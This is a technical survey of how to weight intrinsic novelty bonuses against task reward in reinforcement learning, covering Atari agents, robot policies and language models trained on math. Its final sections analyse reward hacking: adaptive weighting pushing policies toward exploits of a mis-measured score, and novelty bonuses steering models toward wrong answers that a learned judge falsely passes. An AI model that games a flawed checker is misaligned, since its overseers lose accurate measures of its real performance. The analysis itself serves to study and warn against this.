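Designers seldom calculate λ from theory. They usually try several values and keep the one whose agent earns the most task reward. This test is sound as long as the reward measures what they want, as it does in a video game, where the score is the goal. But the search takes a lot of computation, and the best λ differs from task to task and can change during training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the choice matter less, or to adjust λ based on the agent's own results.

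### Putting the two rewards on one scale

The raw error of RND's predictor varies widely between games, and it also changes over the course of training. The same λ can therefore be a strong push in one game and almost nothing in another. Burda and colleagues deal with this by dividing the bonus by σ, a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus return, which is the discounted sum of bonuses:

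r = r_ext + λ·r_int/σ

They also clip every task reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that rewards in the thousands don't overwhelm the bonus, but the agent can then no longer tell a small reward from a large one. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, divided the task reward by a running measure of its spread as well. RND then did better, especially in games where it had scored lower than an agent with no bonus.

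The observations also need to be normalized, because RND's random network can't adapt to the range of its inputs. Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each pixel, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between -5 and 5. They get the initial statistics by having a random agent play for a short while before training. Without normalization, the random network's outputs might hardly differ from one screen to the next, and the bonus would carry little information.

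Another refinement is to estimate the value of the two rewards separately. Algorithms such as PPO predict the future return from each state, called its value, and reinforce actions that turn out better than predicted. Because the total return is the sum of the task return and the bonus return, Burda and colleagues could train a separate value estimate for each and add the two. Each reward can then have its own discount factor and its own rule for what happens when a game ends.

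In their agent, the bonus return continues after "game over". If it stopped there, the agent would lose all future novelty bonuses by dying, and it would become too cautious to try a risky jump towards an unseen room. The task return stops at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this.

Their default discount factors are 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the first from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, and raising the second as well made it worse. The gap between the two works like a hidden second weight. For rewards k steps away, the effective bonus weight is

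λ·(γ_int/γ_ext)ᵏ

With RND's λ of 0.5, the novelty reward's weight relative to the task reward is 0.5 for immediate rewards, 0.20 for rewards 100 steps away and 0.005 for rewards 500 steps away, so the agent looks for novelty close by and for points much further ahead. Using two value estimates did not help by itself. A single estimate did slightly better when both rewards had the same discount factor and both returns stopped at the end of a game.

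Burda and colleagues tested RND on six games with rare rewards. It averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus. In Venture it averaged 1,859 against 0, and in Solaris it scored slightly lower, with 3,282 against 3,387.

A bonus can help most in games like these. Taïga and colleagues' 2019 benchmark covered the whole Atari suite. According to *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022), it compared pseudo-counts, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, RND and noisy networks (which explore by randomly perturbing the network's weights), all using the Rainbow learning algorithm. Its main result, as reported by Chen and colleagues, was that across the suite, bonuses did not consistently beat simple strategies such as ε-greedy, in which the agent takes its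 best-known action most of the time and a random one otherwise. A bonus that helps in Montezuma's Revenge can therefore distract the agent in a game where points are easy to find, and rescaling the rewards does not remove that problem.

### Fixed and decaying weights

One remedy is to start with a large λ and reduce it. Andres and colleagues compared ways of doing so in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys, where the agent receives a reward only when it completes the task. They chose their fixed weights by searching on one of the easiest tasks, and used 0.005 for visit counts and 0.05 for both RND and RIDE. RIDE gives a bonus for actions that change the agent's learned description of its surroundings.

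Their scheduled decay follows a curve set in advance:

λₜ = A + (K − A)/(1 + exp(−16B(1 − t/F)))²⁰

Here K is the starting weight, A is the final weight, F is the planned number of training steps, and B controls the shape of the curve. With K = 0.05, A = 0.0005 and B = 0.5, the weight is about 0.035 halfway through training, about 0.004 three quarters of the way through, and 0.0005 at the end.

Their adaptive decay needs no planned length. After each rollout (a batch of consecutive steps), it compares the bonus G the agent has just collected with the average H over past rollouts:

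λ = λ_fixed·min(G/H, 1)

A rollout with half the usual novelty gets half the usual weight on its novelty bonus. Since the bonus has also halved, its contribution to the reward falls to a quarter of the usual amount, so the agent's incentive to repeat familiar rollouts falls faster than it would with a fixed weight.

In one of the harder tasks, the agent has to find a key, unlock a room and pick up a ball. The table shows how many million training steps the agent needed to reach the best achievable average reward.

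| Weight | Visit counts | RND | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | over 30 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| Several fixed weights in parallel | over 30 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Scheduled decay | 22.9 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Adaptive decay, all past rollouts | over 30 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Adaptive decay, last 1,000 rollouts | over 30 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

Some form of decay beat the fixed weight for every bonus, but no single form was best for all three. Adaptive decay failed badly in one task, which had seven large rooms. RIDE solved it in 4.0 million steps with a fixed weight but had not solved it after 30 million with adaptive decay. Andres and colleagues suspect that very large bonuses early in training inflated the average H and pushed λ too low. When they averaged H over only the last 1,000 rollouts, RIDE needed 3.9 million steps. They ran each setting three times, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

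Changing the bonus helped more than changing its weight. When Andres and colleagues scaled RND's bonus down according to how often the agent had visited a state in the current episode, RND solved the key task in 4.3 million steps with a fixed weight. It also solved the hardest task in 18.5 million steps, which it had failed to do in 50 million steps under any of the five rules in the table.

A schedule also requires guessing when exploration will stop being useful, and that guess was wrong in Forbes and colleagues' test on Montezuma's Revenge.

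### Many weights at once

Instead of picking one λ, a designer can train with many. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, trained 32 policies together, each on its own version of the reward:

rⱼ = r_ext + λⱼ·r_int, with λ₀ = 0 and λ₃₁ = 0.3

Their bonus makes a policy with λ = 0 necessary, because it never fades away completely. It is the product of a short-term and a long-term measure of novelty:

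r_int = (1/√n)·min(max(m, 1), 5)

The pseudo-count n resets at the start of each episode. The multiplier m is RND's error, scaled so that an average error gives 1. As a state becomes familiar over many episodes, m falls to 1 or below and no longer affects the bonus, but the factor based on n still rewards the agent for visiting states that are new within the episode. The bonus will therefore always influence any policy trained with it, so the designer needs another policy trained without it.

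A single neural network learns all 32 policies and takes the index j as an input, so skills learned while exploring can carry over to the policy trained only on the task reward. The discount factor falls from 0.997 at λ = 0 to 0.99 at λ = 0.3.

The agent was much more reliable with the family of policies than with a single exploratory policy. In Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, a single policy with the bonus averaged −9.4, while the family's λ = 0 policy, which gives the bonus no weight, averaged 19.6. In Private Eye, the family raised the average score from about 60,600 to 100,000. The agent scored above the human benchmark in 51 of 57 Atari games.

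The designer still has to choose the maximum of the range. Badia and colleagues found that a maximum of 0.3 did better on average than 0.2 or 0.5 in three games with rare rewards, while the choice made little difference in five games with frequent rewards. They also note that the right maximum depends on the size of the task reward, so a different environment may need a different range.

Never Give Up gives all 32 policies the same amount of playing time, however useless some of them may be for the game at hand. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, replaced this equal split with a bandit algorithm, which treats each pair of λ and discount factor as a slot machine. At the start of each episode the bandit picks a pair, the agent plays the whole episode with the matching policy, and the bandit records the task score. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it picks the j with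 the highest value of

(average task score of policy j over the last 160 episodes) + (a margin that shrinks the more often the agent has played j)

This applies the upper-confidence-bound idea again, this time to whole policies. The 160-episode window matters because the policies keep learning, so old scores are a poor guide to current ones. The bandit ignores the bonus, so it favours a weight only if the policy trained with that weight scores points. An exploratory policy gets no credit for discoveries that only another policy uses to score points, but it still gets chosen sometimes because half of the choices are random.

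Agent57 also splits its estimate of each action's value between two networks:

Q = Q_ext + λⱼ·Q_int

Badia and colleagues compared a single network with separate networks in a small empty room with one coin. Picking up the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the λ = 0 policy should walk straight to it, while a strongly exploratory policy should avoid it and visit every other square. When a single network represented both policies, the λ = 0 policy did worse as the largest λ grew. With separate networks, it worked over a much wider range of weights. The same change took the agent from random play to a nearly optimal score in the Atari game Surround, where a player can also delay winning to see more of the board.

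Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human benchmark in all 57 games. The weights its bandit chose differed between games. In Hero it mostly chose a high λ throughout training, while in Gravitar and James Bond it started with exploratory policies and moved towards exploitative ones. The agent's success can't be attributed to the choice of λ alone, because the bandit also chose the discount factor. A version with no novelty bonus, in which the bandit chose only the discount factor, beat the benchmark in 54 games, up from 52 without the bandit.

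The method needs a lot of experience. Agent57 passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) builds on Agent57 to reduce the experience required.

### A constraint on task return

Chen and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from the requirement that the bonus must not cost the agent any task return. Let J_ext(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and J_mix(π) its expected return with the bonus included. EIPO looks for the policy that

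maximises J_mix(π), subject to J_ext(π) = max J_ext(π′)

where the maximum on the right runs over all policies π′. Only policies that are already the best possible at the task meet this constraint, and the bonus merely chooses among them. Potential-based bonuses aim for the same result by making the extra rewards cancel.

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a penalty, with a Lagrange multiplier α ≥ 0 that sets the size of the penalty:

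min over α, max over π: J_mix(π) + α·[J_ext(π) − max J_ext(π′)]

The bracket is zero for a policy that meets the constraint and negative for any other. Task reward now appears once in J_mix and α times in the penalty, so the policy in effect trains on

(1 + α)·r_ext + r_int

which is the same as using a bonus weight of λ = 1/(1 + α). At α = 0 the weight is 1. At 0.5, where EIPO starts, it is 0.67, and at 9 it is 0.1.

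The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as a stand-in. Training then alternates between this task policy and the mixed policy, which also receives the bonus:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the task policy learns from that experience. Anything useful that the mixed policy finds while exploring reaches the task policy in this way.
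2. When this stops making progress, the roles switch. The task policy plays, and the mixed policy learns from its experience. The signal for each step is r_ext + r_int + α·A, where A measures how much better the step turned out for the task than the task policy's value estimate predicted.
3. When this stops making progress too, EIPO updates the multiplier and returns to the first step.

The update is

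α ← α − 0.005·[J_ext(π_mix) − J_ext(π_task)]

If the mixed policy earns less task return than the task policy, the bracket is negative, so the multiplier rises and the bonus weight falls. If the mixed policy earns more, exploration has found something the task policy doesn't yet exploit, and the bonus weight rises.

Each policy learns from experience that the other collected, which works only if the two behave alike. EIPO therefore limits how far their action probabilities can diverge in an update, and its derivation assumes that they are identical at the start of step 2. To check whether this similarity explained the results, Chen and colleagues tested Decoupled-RND, an earlier method that keeps two policies close but does not constrain task return. When both were compared with training on task reward alone, Decoupled-RND did no better than ordinary RND with normalised task rewards.

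In a small grid world, the agent earns 1 point for each step it spends at a spot at the top of the map, while dots in a corridor at the bottom change position every episode and so always look new. The agent trained with RND was drawn to the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus. The agent trained with EIPO did better than both. EIPO's multiplier, α, fell for the first half-million steps, levelled off when the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million steps as the agent turned to collecting it.

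### EIPO on 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. They estimated the probability that a run of one method outscores a run of another on the same game, counting ties as half. Against an agent trained on task reward alone, RND's probability was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding the bonus with one fixed weight gave no measurable improvement. EIPO's probability against the same agent was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67).

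In James Bond, the agent with no bonus averaged 13,416 points, RND 3,972 and EIPO 15,352. In Montezuma's Revenge, the averages were 0.2, 2,280 and 2,485, in the same order. EIPO thus avoided RND's loss relative to the no-bonus agent in James Bond and kept RND's gain in Montezuma's Revenge.

It also beat a version of RND with a steadily decaying bonus weight, with probability 0.59. In most games α rose during training, which amounts to a decay in λ. In some games α fell and the bonus weight rose, which would not happen under a decay schedule. In Carnival, for example, the score jumped late in training while the weight was rising.

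Chen and colleagues report that EIPO outperformed RND even when they tuned λ separately for each of six games, trying five values in each. To make the bonus about as large as the task reward, they needed λ = 5 in Venture and λ = 388 in Enduro. The relative size of the bonus was a poor guide to performance. In James Bond, which is supposed to need little exploration, a bonus larger than the task reward worked better than a very small one.

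The probability of winning doesn't measure how large the wins are. In the 30 games where RND beats task reward alone, EIPO's mean score was 436 times that of the agent with no bonus. Nearly all of that comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent with no bonus scored almost nothing, so the median better describes a typical game that rewards exploration. The median score relative to the agent with no bonus was 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND, so EIPO gave up a little of RND's advantage in such a game.

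The gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module without changing EIPO's settings. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so the agent gets a large curiosity bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the damage there but did poorly in Enduro, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its inability to switch the bonus off completely. The formula λ = 1/(1 + α) is consistent with that explanation, because no finite α brings λ to zero.

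### A weight for each state

EIPO was a strong argument in 2022 for letting λ change during training, but later work has taken other approaches. Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping (AIRS), from 2023, uses a bandit to switch between different kinds of bonus. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, object that both methods apply the same weight in every state at any given moment. An agent may know one part of its environment thoroughly and another hardly at all, and exploring from some states leads to task reward far more often than exploring from others.

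Their method, ACWI, trains a small network to output a multiplier b(s) for each state, between 0.1 and 2, so that the weight becomes

λ(s) = 0.001·b(s)

The network learns from the correlation between the weighted bonus at each step and G, the discounted task return from that step onwards:

loss = −corr(b(s)·r_int, G) + 0.001·mean[(log b(s))²]

The first term raises b where a large bonus tends to come before a high task return, and lowers it elsewhere. The second term pulls b towards 1 so that noisy data doesn't push it to extreme values. The network takes one training step before each policy update.

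Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with five fixed weights on five MiniGrid tasks, running each setting five times. In four of the tasks, successes were rare but frequent enough for the network to learn from. On those four, ACWI performed best or among the best, learned faster early on, and varied less between runs. In two of them, b had dropped close to its minimum of 0.1 in most states by the end of training, so the agent had largely stopped exploring even though no schedule had been set to reduce exploration.

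The fifth task was a large empty room with a distant goal. Nearly every return was zero, so the bonus had nothing to correlate with, and b stayed near 1 until the agent happened to reach the goal. ACWI therefore behaves like a fixed weight when returns are almost all zero, which is when designers usually add a bonus.

The fixed weights in the comparison ranged from 0.1 to 2, and the paper does not make clear whether they were multiplied by 0.001, as ACWI's were. If they were not, the smallest fixed weight was 50 times ACWI's largest, and part of the improvement may come from using a smaller bonus. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test EIPO or AIRS, so their results don't show whether a weight for each state is better than a single weight that adapts.

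Correlation can also mislead, because states close to the goal come before high returns whether or not exploring there helped. A network trained on this loss may therefore raise the bonus where the agent already succeeds instead of where it still has something to discover.

### A budget for novelty

The robot-learning method Venture, which has nothing to do with the Atari game, goes back to a weight that the designer sets once. Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, works with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it completes a task and 0 otherwise. The bonus is RND's error e, standardised with a running mean a and a running standard deviation s, with negative values set to zero:

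r_int = max((e − a)/s, 0)

The weight follows from a budget. On average, the novelty return of a whole episode should equal one tenth of the reward for one success:

λ = 0.1/(average sum of r_int over an episode)

If an episode has 32 decisions and the bonus averages 0.4 at each, the sum is 12.8 and λ is 0.1/12.8, or about 0.0078. The aim is to stop a robot from dropping an object just because doing so is new. Under this rule, doubling the novelty return is worth as much as raising the success rate by 10 percentage points, which a designer can understand without knowing anything about prediction errors. On a task the robot never solves, it learns only from the bonus.

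The rule depends on good starting statistics. Yardımcı replayed 900 stored episodes in 205 rounds to see whether the novelty return would stay near its target. With statistics taken from the first batch, the novelty return dropped to between 0.04 and 0.05 times the reward for one success for the next four rounds, then settled at 0.08 to 0.09 times. When the statistics started at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it averaged 2.3 to 2.9 times that reward from the fifth round on, probably because λ was set while the standardised errors were still tiny and stayed fixed as they grew to their normal size. These figures are projections from stored episodes, but a robot trained with the weight from the second setup would get more reward by looking for novelty than by succeeding.

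The first pair of training runs had the better starting statistics, and the bonus did not help with the tasks it was meant for. Both runs trained on 90 simulated tasks, including 65 that the starting policy had never solved. On those 65, the run with the bonus succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes, and the run without it succeeded in 5 of 1,106.

The bonus may have helped the robot keep its old skills. On ten tasks not used in this training, the starting policy succeeded in 74 of 100 episodes. The run with the bonus ended at 75 and the run without it at 66, but a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and there was only one run of each kind.

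Yardımcı's plan for further experiments includes a useful test of whether λ is too small. If the bonus doesn't lead the robot to more novel states, it is too weak and λ should be larger. If the robot reaches more novel states but still fails, a larger λ won't help, and the bonus would have to measure something else, such as how fast the prediction error is falling.

### If the measured return is wrong

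Every method here that adjusts λ by results uses the measured task return, and Venture's budget is expressed in units of the reward for a success. They all assume that this measurement is what the designer wants. If it isn't, EIPO's constraint can keep the novelty reward from lowering the measured return and still let it lower performance on what the designer wants.

Let Ĵ(π) be the task return as measured, J(π) its true value, and E(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) the amount by which the measurement overstates it. A policy π that meets EIPO's constraint has the highest measured return of all, so Ĵ(π) is at least Ĵ(π*), where π* is the policy that is truly best. Substituting J + E for Ĵ on both sides and rearranging gives

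J(π*) − J(π) ≤ E(π) − E(π*)

If the measurement is perfect, the right-hand side is zero and the bonus causes no loss. If the measurement is off by at most ε for every policy, the loss is at most 2ε. If it can overstate some policy's return without limit, the constraint does not bound the loss.

Suppose one policy does the task as intended, with true and measured returns of 8, and another exploits an error in the score, with a true return of 2 and a measured return of 10. Only the second policy meets EIPO's constraint. If the mixed policy does the task as intended while the task policy exploits the error, the mixed policy's measured return is 2 points lower. EIPO responds as if the bonus had caused this shortfall by distracting the mixed policy from the task. It raises α, which pushes the mixed policy towards the exploit.

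The bonus can also lead the mixed policy to the error. If the mixed policy finds it while exploring, the task policy learns to exploit it in step 1, and the mixed policy has to match the inflated return from then on.

The other adaptive methods have the same weakness. Agent57's bandit would favour whichever λ most reliably led to the inflated score, and ACWI would raise the bonus in the states leading up to that score. Venture's budget limits how much a robot can earn from novelty but has no effect on episodes that the checker wrongly counts as successes.

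## Paying for novelty only on success, or only to a separate explorer

A designer who can't find a good λ can limit the harm from a bad one. One way is to give the bonus only when the agent succeeds at the task, or to cap it at a fraction of the task reward. Another is to give the bonus to a separate policy, the explorer, which gathers experience for a policy that trains on task reward alone. Recent tests of both approaches have mostly used language models that solve math problems, where a program checks each final answer.

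### A gate on the bonus

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, use this reward for their explorers:

r = r_correct + λ·r_int·[correct] + r_length

Here r_correct is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so only correct answers receive the bonus. The last term is a penalty between −1 and 0 for answers near the length limit. The bonus r_int is a non-negative RND error computed from the language model's internal activations.

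A correct answer gets at least 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, when it is completely familiar and as long as the limit allows, while a wrong answer gets at most −1 + 0 + 0 = −1. Neither figure contains λ, so every correct answer outranks every wrong one by at least 1 point, however large λ is. Without the gate, a wrong answer of normal length would get −1 + λ·r_int and would outrank a familiar correct answer once λ·r_int passed 2. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus to all answers, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage".

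The gate keeps right answers ranked above wrong ones, but training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, samples a group of answers to the same question. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

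A group of four answers might contain two wrong ones, a familiar correct one with a novelty of 0, and an unusual correct one with a novelty of 1. At λ = 0.5 the rewards are −1, −1, 1 and 1.5, and their mean is 0.125. Both correct answers are above the mean, so training makes them more likely. At λ = 5 the rewards are −1, −1, 1 and 6, and their mean is 1.25. The familiar correct answer is now below the mean, so training makes it less likely.

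Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when all the answers in a group are correct. Their task rewards are then equal, so only the bonus differs between them, and the division cancels λ. A weight of 0.001 produces practically the same advantages as a weight of 1,000, so even a tiny λ gives a full-strength push towards novelty on every question the model already answers reliably. DAPO, the refinement of GRPO that Punjwani and Goldblum use, avoids this by discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

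*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding the bonus after the division. A correct answer's advantage is never negative before the bonus, so adding the bonus can't make it negative. Only correct answers receive the bonus. Its size depends on how much a numerical summary of the answer differs from those of recent correct answers to the same question and of the rest of the group, and ranges from 0 for a near-copy to 1 for an answer quite unlike them. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, the bonus raised average pass@1 (the chance that a single sampled answer is right) over six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%. It raised pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 is right) from 66.4% to 70.6%.

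The weight still mattered. Hu and colleagues varied it in a version of their method that also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions. Average pass@1 was 48.0% at a weight of 0, 48.2% at 0.5, 52.0% at 1 and 41.6% at 5, the last well below GRPO with no additions. Right answers outranked wrong ones at all four weights, but a large weight made new right answers count far more than familiar ones. In a group where half the answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 before the bonus. At a weight of 5, a completely new right answer has an advantage of 6, so it counts six times as much in the policy update as a familiar one.

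### A cap on the bonus

Curiosity-Driven Exploration, from Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, also pays for unusual wrong answers but limits how much they can earn:

r = r_ext + λ·min(|r_ext|/κ, α·B)

B is the average surprisal of the answer's tokens under the current policy, so it measures how unusual the answer is for the policy now, without tracking earlier answers. Dai and colleagues had first tried a count bonus, which sorted answers into cells by their numerical summaries and counted visits to each cell. Most answers landed in the same few cells, so the counts did little to show which reasoning was new.

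With their settings of κ = 3 and α = 1, and a task reward of 1 or −1, the bonus can't exceed λ/3. At λ = 1, correct answers receive a total reward between 1 and 1.33, and wrong answers between −1 and −0.67. If the task reward were 1 or 0 instead, the cap for wrong answers would be zero, so only correct answers could earn a bonus.

Wrong answers get the bonus so that confident mistakes receive a larger penalty than hesitant ones. A mistake that the policy makes confidently, with B = 0.1, gets −0.9, while one it makes hesitantly, with B = 0.4, gets −0.67. In ordinary GRPO training, the model started out more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference disappeared as training went on, whereas it lasted in training with the bonus.

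Even with the cap, the effect of the bonus depended on how λ changed over time. The best schedule kept λ high early on and then cut it abruptly. With it, the bonus raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. A cosine-shaped decay gave 49.7% and a linear one 48.7%, while a constant λ left the average at 48.2%.

Standardisation also weakens the cap. If every answer in a group is wrong, the bonus accounts for all the differences in reward, and GRPO scales them up to the usual size. The policy then moves towards its least confident mistakes as strongly as it would normally move towards a right answer.

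### Two policies with different rewards

Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy trained on r_ext + λ·r_int is a biased estimate of the best policy for the task until the bonus has faded, which can take longer than the available training time. They showed this in a grid world by giving agents 20 episodes from a skilled policy at the start. An agent with no bonus quickly learned to go to the goal, while one with a bonus kept wandering. Their own method trains one policy on the task reward and another on the bonus, then picks actions that are likely under both policies. Its task policy learned as fast as the agent with no bonus, from data that covered far more of the grid.

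Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, instead use only the explorer to collect data. The explorer trains on the task reward plus the bonus, and a second policy learns from the explorer's experience using only the task reward. This second policy resembles the zero-weight policy in Never Give Up. In EIPO, a later method, the two policies take turns collecting data.

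One study tested nine values of the novelty weight λ, from 0.01 to 100, in two small environments. In DeepSea, a grid where the agent has to reach the far corner, two of the three decoupled algorithms came close to the best possible return at almost every weight. The ordinary algorithms were more sensitive, especially to large weights. In Hallway, the goal lies partway along a corridor and the agent has to stay there to keep earning reward. No algorithm, decoupled or not, learned much there at the largest or smallest weights. A strongly curious explorer probably moves past the goal too often for the second policy to learn the value of staying. Decoupling removes λ from the second policy's reward, but λ still affects the experience that policy learns from.

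Learning from another policy's actions can make updates unstable. The usual correction multiplies each update by the task policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the explorer's. If the explorer takes an action 1% of the time and the task policy would take it 90% of the time, that ratio is 90, and a few such actions can dominate an update. Schäfer and colleagues found that erratic ratios seemed to coincide with some of the drops in return. Penalising differences between the two policies reduced the problem, but it also restricts how the explorer can act.

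### Passing on answers instead of updates

Exploration-Distillation, or ExpDis, is Punjwani and Goldblum's version of this separation for language models. The explorer hands over finished answers, so no ratios are needed. One round has four steps:

1. An explorer starts as a copy of the current model and trains with the gated bonus.
2. A filter keeps answers that are correct, finish within a token budget and contain no repetition loops. It then keeps only the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
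3. A student, which starts from the same model as the explorer, learns to imitate those answers. This is the distillation.
4. The student trains with DAPO on the correctness reward, without a bonus.

The full method runs several explorers in parallel and repeats the round, starting each new round from the previous round's student. Over four rounds, λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25, which worked better than holding it at 0.5. The table gives average results for Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks. Every trained model had 300 reinforcement learning steps in total, except in the longer DAPO run.

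| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.42 | 73.82 |
| DAPO | 45.63 | 74.64 |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.08 | 74.43 |
| DAPO for four times as many steps | 47.28 | 76.24 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.93 | 77.83 |
| ExpDis, full method | 51.81 | 83.04 |

Gating alone didn't make the direct bonus useful. The gated bonus lowered pass@1 by about half a point on this model and by about 0.4 points on each of two others. Punjwani and Goldblum also tried direct weights from 0.25 to 2, and the bonus again lowered accuracy relative to DAPO.

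It is less clear how much of ExpDis's gain comes from novelty. Punjwani and Goldblum don't report results for a student whose explorer trained at λ = 0, so filtering and imitation could account for part of it. On the competition benchmark AIME24, the complete round scored 52.76%, against 50.05% for DAPO. The score fell to 49.79% without the filter and to 49.84% without the student's own reinforcement learning.

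Student accuracy peaked when the explorer's novelty weight λ was near 0.5, and even a very large weight left the student better than the starting model. At λ = 2, the explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers per AIME24 problem. Each problem has only one right answer, so at least 22 of these were wrong, even though the gate gave no novelty reward for wrong answers. That explorer's student was less varied than a model trained with plain DAPO, giving 7.9 different answers per problem compared with 8.5.

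The direct bonus also modestly reduced abilities that the mathematics reward doesn't measure. The model trained with it scored below the starting model on tests of general knowledge, logic puzzles and following instructions, while the ExpDis student did not. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward for mathematics, so nothing in training would repair the damage. Restricting the bonus to a separate explorer may not be the only reason the student avoided these losses, because its reinforcement learning also lasted 100 steps instead of 300, at a fifth of the learning rate.

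Hu and colleagues improved the same Qwen3-1.7B model by 4 points with a direct, gated bonus, so a direct bonus doesn't always fail. They used a different measure of novelty, added the bonus after standardisation, and trained on 512 questions per step, compared with 4 for Punjwani and Goldblum. Any of these differences could explain the better result. They tested only mathematics, so their model may have lost other abilities unnoticed.

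### An agent that gained nothing from a bonus

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a language model to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions needed two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of search. With 64 attempts and 5 rounds, the starting model solved 77 of 100 of these two-search questions, and GRPO with a plain correctness reward raised this to 81.

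A second run added a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. It solved 78 questions, including four that the starting model had missed, but it missed three that the starting model had solved. The plain run gained five and lost one.

The run with the bonus stopped at step 700 of 1,000 because of a memory conflict on a shared computer, and Zhai and colleagues call the result "indicative rather than definitive". The plain run was also at 78 at step 850, so the shorter training could explain the whole gap. They suggest the bonus had little to add anyway, because the starting model already tried about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts.

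This bonus was given to failed attempts as well as successful ones. If all eight attempts in a group fail and only one earns the bonus, standardisation gives that attempt an advantage of 2.6, the same as a lone success among seven failures would get without a bonus. So on questions the agent always fails, the weight of 0.1 has no effect on the advantage, even though a failed attempt can earn at most 0.1 and a successful one earns at least 1. On these questions, the agent learns to retrieve unusual paragraphs as strongly as it would learn to answer correctly.

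### When the checker passes wrong answers

A gate rewards novelty among the answers that pass the check, whether or not they are right. Even a reliable math checker typically checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Punjwani and Goldblum found that the novelty bonus tended to make explorers' reasoning support their final answers less well, though the effect was mild by the last round.

The problem is larger with a learned judge, which can pass answers that are simply wrong. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a question:

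- 60 are right and use a familiar method, with a novelty of 0.1.
- 5 are wrong in unusual ways that the judge misses, with a novelty of 0.9.
- 35 are wrong, and the judge rejects them.

The judge gives 1 for a pass and −1 for a rejection, and the gate adds the bonus to every pass. At λ = 0.5, a right answer gets 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, and a false pass gets 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. The gate still keeps every rejected answer below every passed one, but false passes now rank above right answers.

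To see where this leads, suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Dai and colleagues use an idealised update of this form in their analysis. Each round multiplies the ratio of false passes to right answers by exp(0.8λ), because the two differ in novelty by 0.8. After five rounds the policy looks like this:

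| λ | Answers the judge passes | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | 92% |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | 82% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 62% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 18% |

The policy started with 65% passing and 60% right, so the success measured by the judge is the same in every row. At λ = 0.5 nearly all of the real improvement is gone, and at λ = 1 the policy is far worse than it was at the start.

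The calculation keeps novelty fixed, but a real bonus would fade as the false passes became familiar. The shift would then stop but not reverse, because right answers and false passes would both get a reward of 1, which leaves their ratio unchanged. For the same reason, lowering λ to zero late in training doesn't undo the damage in this model. The bonus may also fade slowly, because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than to be right.

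The result depends on the false passes being more novel than the right answers. If the right answers were more novel, the same bonus would shrink the share of false passes. A designer therefore needs to know how often the judge is wrong about novel answers, which its overall record may not show. In the example, 92% of the answers the judge passes at the start are right, but every novel answer it passes is wrong.

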